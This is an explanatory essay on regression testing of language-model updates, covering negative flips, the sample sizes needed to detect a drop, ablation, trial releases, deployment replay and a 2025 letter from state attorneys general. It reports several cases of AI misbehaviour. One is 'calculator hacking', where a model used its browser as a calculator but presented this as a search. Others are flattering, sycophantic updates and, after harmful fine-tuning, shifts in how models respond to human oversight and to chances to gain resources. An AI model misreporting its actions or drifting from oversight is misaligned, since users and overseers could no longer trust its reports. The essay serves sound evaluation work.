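A negative flip occurs when a new version of a model gets wrong a test item that the old version got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that flip this way. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example from the open model Qwen. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older version gave the accepted answer, the blue whale, but the newer one chose the howler monkey.

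Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, looked for such changes in three OpenAI models. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation. As a check, they shuffled the answers 1,000 times between the two models being compared, and the method found no reliable changes.

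| Update | Test | Change in average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
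| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even the largest average gain came with reliable losses on 6% of the questions. The shares may be smaller in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often got the same question right on one try and wrong on another.

That inconsistency also makes a single run of each version a poor test. Xu and Wu picked one answer per question at random from each model and found 175 apparent negative flips across all their comparisons. Only 87 were reliable regressions, and this method missed another 115.

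Averaging across different behaviors causes a similar problem. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, the overall score did not change, although the models' responses to human oversight and to chances to gain resources clearly shifted.

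One of Kaplan's models can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, but they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code to shorten waits. A change like that could expose a fault that tests at a higher setting had missed.

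Testing only the answers most likely to break would take less work, but nobody has a dependable way to pick them. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs on updates to open models, including the new model's confidence and how far the two versions' predictions differed. No sign worked best for every task or every update. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates with smaller average gains, so a small change in average performance doesn't show that an update is harmless.

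### Five changes make 32 versions

Suppose a company has five changes ready to ship. Each can be on or off, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible versions of the product. Testing the unchanged product and each change alone covers six of them. The other 26 go untested, including the version with all five changes, which the company plans to release.

The most useful extra test covers all the changes together. If it reveals a fault, the company can remove one change at a time, which takes five more tests. Anthropic used this kind of ablation to trace a 3% drop in Claude Code's performance to its word limits.

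Removing one change at a time fails when either of two changes can cause the fault alone, because the remaining one still causes it. Grok's published "politically incorrect" line and the old instructions that xAI says it restored by accident could have been such a pair. To find such pairs, a company would also have to remove changes two at a time, which adds ten versions. That is manageable for lines in a system prompt, but each version of a change made in training may need its own training run, so a company would probably test the full combination and only a few others.

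### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the old version of a product succeeds on 70% of tasks and the new one appears to succeed on 67%. Chance alone could produce that difference if the company tested too few tasks. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance, and researchers often take a difference seriously only if it is at least two standard errors.

If each version gets its own *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ *n*), or √(0.42 ÷ *n*). For 3 points to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.015, which gives *n* = 0.42 ÷ 0.015², or about 1,870 tasks per version. Even then, a real 3-point drop would reach that threshold only about half the time, because the measured drop would fall below 3 points as often as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 3,700 tasks per version.

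Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because neither version can get an easier set by chance. Suppose 5% of tasks go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right. The average still falls by 3 points, but the other 93% of tasks have the same result in both versions. For that drop to equal two standard errors, the test needs (0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²) ÷ 0.015², or about 310 tasks.

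The saving shrinks when more tasks change in both directions. If 15% get worse and 12% get better, the company needs about 1,200 tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the two versions question by question because of this saving.

Random variation in a model's answers produces some of these changes, even between two runs of the same version. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Averaging the scores from several answers to each question reduces it. In a 198-question example from Miller, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

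Wider testing also produces more false alarms. If a company runs 20 unrelated tests on a harmless change, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more tasks to detect the same regressions. Repeating a suspicious test on new questions is often easier.

### Trial releases and replayed conversations

A company can also give a new version to a small group of users first. If there are no failures in 3,000 conversations, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a product with 10 million conversations a day could produce 10,000 failures in that time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

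These figures assume that someone would notice every failure and that the trial users resemble everyone else. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a trial of 3,000 people would include about two. Those users are the most likely to be harmed by a flattering update, but the update could pass the trial with almost no testing on them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict rare failures from a small test. For each test request, the method estimates the probability that the model will give the bad response, even if that probability is tiny. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of requests grows, so a company can forecast failures among up to a thousand times as many requests as it tested.

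OpenAI has developed a method for testing a new model on real conversations without exposing users to it. The method takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write another. Automated graders then look for known faults and new ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations.

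When the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half after release, the method had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had drawn bad responses before, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Those percentages could come from as few as 13 comparisons, so the usual tests' true accuracy may be higher or lower.

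Even so, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about GPT-6 Luna's reported scores on rules for teenagers, which come from a similar kind of difficult test.

Williams and colleagues also report that, across all 20 kinds of misbehavior they tracked for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual figure was 35.2. The forecast was probably too low mainly because the replay did not reproduce ChatGPT's tools accurately.

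OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that simulating deployment would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This is encouraging because the method doesn't require anyone to think of the fault in advance. But OpenAI already knew about the fault when it reached this conclusion, and it says the method cannot measure behavior that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

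Replay might have caught ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 because it uses real requests, but only if the graders treated excessive praise as a fault. It would probably have missed the Claude Code bug that erased the model's reasoning, unless Anthropic had replayed whole sessions, including pauses, through the complete product.

Outsiders can make only limited use of the method because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally can't see private conversations. When OpenAI tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chats, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough to give an outside auditor a rough warning.

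### Whether wider review reduces regressions

There is fairly good evidence that wider testing finds regressions. Anthropic's broader tests found the word-limit problem that narrower ones had missed. In a small trial of software for testing text classifiers, *Alteron* (2026) made 81 comparisons across three updates and flagged 16 regressions. By the software's own rules, 11 of the 16 were serious enough to block a release.

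There is much weaker evidence that companies with wider reviews release fewer regressions. A company can find a fault and ship anyway, as xAI did with the more sycophantic Grok 4.1. No study appears to have compared otherwise similar updates that went through narrow and wide reviews. A company could run one by randomly assigning its smaller updates to a narrow or wide review, then replaying the same conversations after release to count regressions in both groups.

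Outsiders can't easily make the comparison themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that companies publish release notes but rarely disclose regressions. OpenAI's reports on its autumn 2026 updates are a partial exception, and the cases can include those updates only because OpenAI published the reports.

The evidence for preventing negative flips during training is more direct. *MUSCLE* tested an add-on that keeps a new model's behavior closer to the old one's. The add-on lowered the rate of negative flips while mostly preserving the gains. Sheng and Lu instead sent risky requests back to the old model, but they describe this approach only as a proof of concept.

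### Why the cases give no failure rate

The cases from Google Photos to GPT-6.2 don't show how often fixes fail, because the total number of fixes is unknown. These cases are known because something went wrong or a company chose to publish its results, while fixes that work rarely make the news. Ten public failures would be a failure rate of 10% among 100 fixes, but 0.1% among 10,000.

Software researchers can avoid this problem by starting from a sample of fixes rather than failures, so that successful fixes are counted too. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system, then counted the faulty ones.

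*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a software development blog post, quotes the analyst Capers Jones's estimate that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. In very complex and badly structured programs, the figure has exceeded 20%. These rates make it plausible that fixes to chatbots often cause new faults too, but they can't be applied directly because a chatbot has to handle almost any request and its faults are often matters of degree. Whether a fix counts as faulty therefore depends on how many behaviors someone tests and how large a decline they consider important.

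*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines a related pattern, in which the fix for one regression introduces another. ChatGPT's repeated changes of tone after GPT-4o look a little like such a chain, but not every change was a repair, because some users just had different tastes.

Even a systematic record of fixes can be biased. *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) describes earlier research finding that more severe bugs were less likely to be linked to the code that fixed them. The publicized AI cases probably have the opposite bias and overrepresent faults that are offensive, funny or easy to screenshot. A chatbot that talked about goblins would attract much more attention than one that became slightly worse at explaining drug interactions.

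The cases also overrepresent companies that publish detailed accounts of their failures. OpenAI and Anthropic appear often partly for this reason, so their frequency here is weak evidence that they make more mistakes than other companies.

The cases also cannot show that narrow fixes are riskier than other changes. Xu and Wu studied general upgrades from one model to the next and found reliable regressions in every comparison. To show that narrowness is the problem, a researcher would have to compare narrow fixes with broader updates of similar size.

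Timing can also mislead about whether a fix caused a failure. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more within a single ChatGPT release than from one release to the next, although unannounced system prompt edits may explain some of that variation. This matters most for cases without a published ablation, such as Grok's praise of Musk in November 2025.

Researchers could estimate a failure rate for one type of fix, edits to system prompts. xAI and Anthropic publish many of their system prompts, so researchers could list the edits, choose 100 at random, and run the versions before and after each edit on the same requests. If seven of the 100 caused a clear regression, the true rate for such edits would probably be between 3% and 14%. The study would have to use models that are still available, and it would not measure the failure rate of fixes made through training.

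### When people disagree about the right behavior

A test's result can depend heavily on what counts as a good answer. When Xu and Wu used a strict check of instruction following, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5. With a looser check that allowed small formatting differences, the drop was only 0.04 points. The update may therefore have made the product worse for a program that needs the exact format to process an answer, but not for a person reading it.

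People can settle a disagreement about formatting by saying what they need the answer for. They will have a harder time agreeing on what a picture of "a doctor" should look like, or how warmly ChatGPT should respond to a lonely person. Google could have measured how often Gemini varied people's race in historical scenes, and almost everyone would have called the German soldiers a mistake. But testing could not have determined which mix of people Gemini should show when the user doesn't specify one.

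Kaplan avoided such disputes by using only questions with an aligned answer that no reasonable reviewer would reject. This makes sense for measuring small changes accurately, but a company that followed the same rule for all its tests would leave out many of the subjects that its users disagree about most.

Tests are still useful for these subjects if they measure how often a model does each thing without calling either one correct. A company can then compare the results with what it intended. If it has also published that intention, outsiders can tell whether a change was an accident or a decision they dislike. In June 2025, Musk treated an accurate answer from Grok about political violence as a fault, so a test built to his standard would have counted the later, wrong answer as an improvement.

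### Releasing quickly and correcting mistakes

A company could respond to these limits by testing less and relying on rollback. If no test can anticipate everything users will do, the company may learn more from a few days of real use than from another month of testing. Delay also means that users keep encountering the fault the fix was meant to remove. OpenAI's October 2025 update, for example, improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, and waiting another month would have left those people with the worse model for longer.

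A fast rollback limits the damage only after someone notices the problem. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within about five days, and Anthropic removed Claude Code's word limits in four. But the bug that erased Claude's reasoning lasted 15 days, and OpenAI took months to find the cause of the goblin problem.

Companies can look for faults without waiting for complaints. OpenAI uses AI models to search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and found that these were about twice as likely to violate its rules for model behavior. This method could expose careless or rude answers sooner, but it would be much less useful for finding flattery, which tends to please the user.

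A rollback also can't undo harm that has already happened. Someone who stopped taking medication because ChatGPT encouraged it may be in the hospital by the time OpenAI restores the old model. Programmers may have already added Claude's faulty code to their own products. When a company trains new models on old models' answers, a fault can outlast the version that produced it, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5.

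Returning to an earlier model can cause regressions too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether search results are relevant. It found that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7%, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments. OpenAI had to weigh the same kind of loss when it decided how far to roll back GPT-4o.

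Quick release is therefore most reasonable when a fault would be easy to notice, would do little harm before the company reversed it, and would have no lasting effects. A small trial limits the harm done before the reversal. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the product has 10 million conversations a day, a full release produces 4,000 failures in four days. A release to 1% of users produces 40, which is enough to find the problem if someone is looking for it. For changes that affect medical advice or people in crisis, even 40 may be too many, so it makes sense to test those changes more widely before any release.

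### The attorneys general's demands

In a letter dated December 9, state attorneys general (2025) rejected the quick release of chatbots that could endanger people. They wrote that the industry's "move fast and break things" approach "cannot apply when what you may break are the lives" of their residents. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday and others led the 42-member coalition. The attorneys general of California and Texas did not sign, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*.

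The letter went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. It concerned "sycophantic" and "delusional" outputs and cited OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update as evidence that training on users' ratings can encourage flattery. The attorneys general made 16 requests and asked the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026. The requests included:

- safety tests for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before a model's public release
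- publication of the results before release
- permission for independent researchers to test products before release and publish their findings without the company's approval
- procedures for recalling a product if the company can't stop dangerous outputs
- a public record of incidents and of the changes made in response
- direct notice to users who may have received harmful outputs
- separation of decisions about safety from efforts to increase revenue.

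The letter warned that companies might already be violating state laws on defective products, deceptive practices and the protection of children, though it did not create new law. It also said that companies still have a duty to watch for harmful outputs after release and correct them, even if they tested beforehand.

Outside testing could have made a difference before the GPT-4o update was released in April 2025, because an independent tester with no stake in how often users came back might have given more weight to the doubts of OpenAI's staff. A public record of incidents would also help researchers count failures, though they would still need to know how many fixes had succeeded.

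The letter's requests focus on faults that had already caused public alarm, so a company could satisfy the testing requests without looking for needless refusals or inaccurate pictures. The letter also defines "delusional" output so broadly that it includes anything false, which every language model sometimes produces.

The other weakness is timing. The attorneys general asked for tests before a company offers a model to the public, but several of the worst failures came from changes to products people were already using. Read literally, the request might not cover an edit to Grok's system prompt, because such an edit doesn't change the model.

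*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a rule that would cover it. A company would keep a fixed set of tests, including past failures, and rerun them whenever it changed the model, the prompts, the product's search method, or a large part of the documents it searches. These tests would be more reliable at catching the return of an old fault than at revealing a new one, so the company would also need to keep adding requests from real use.
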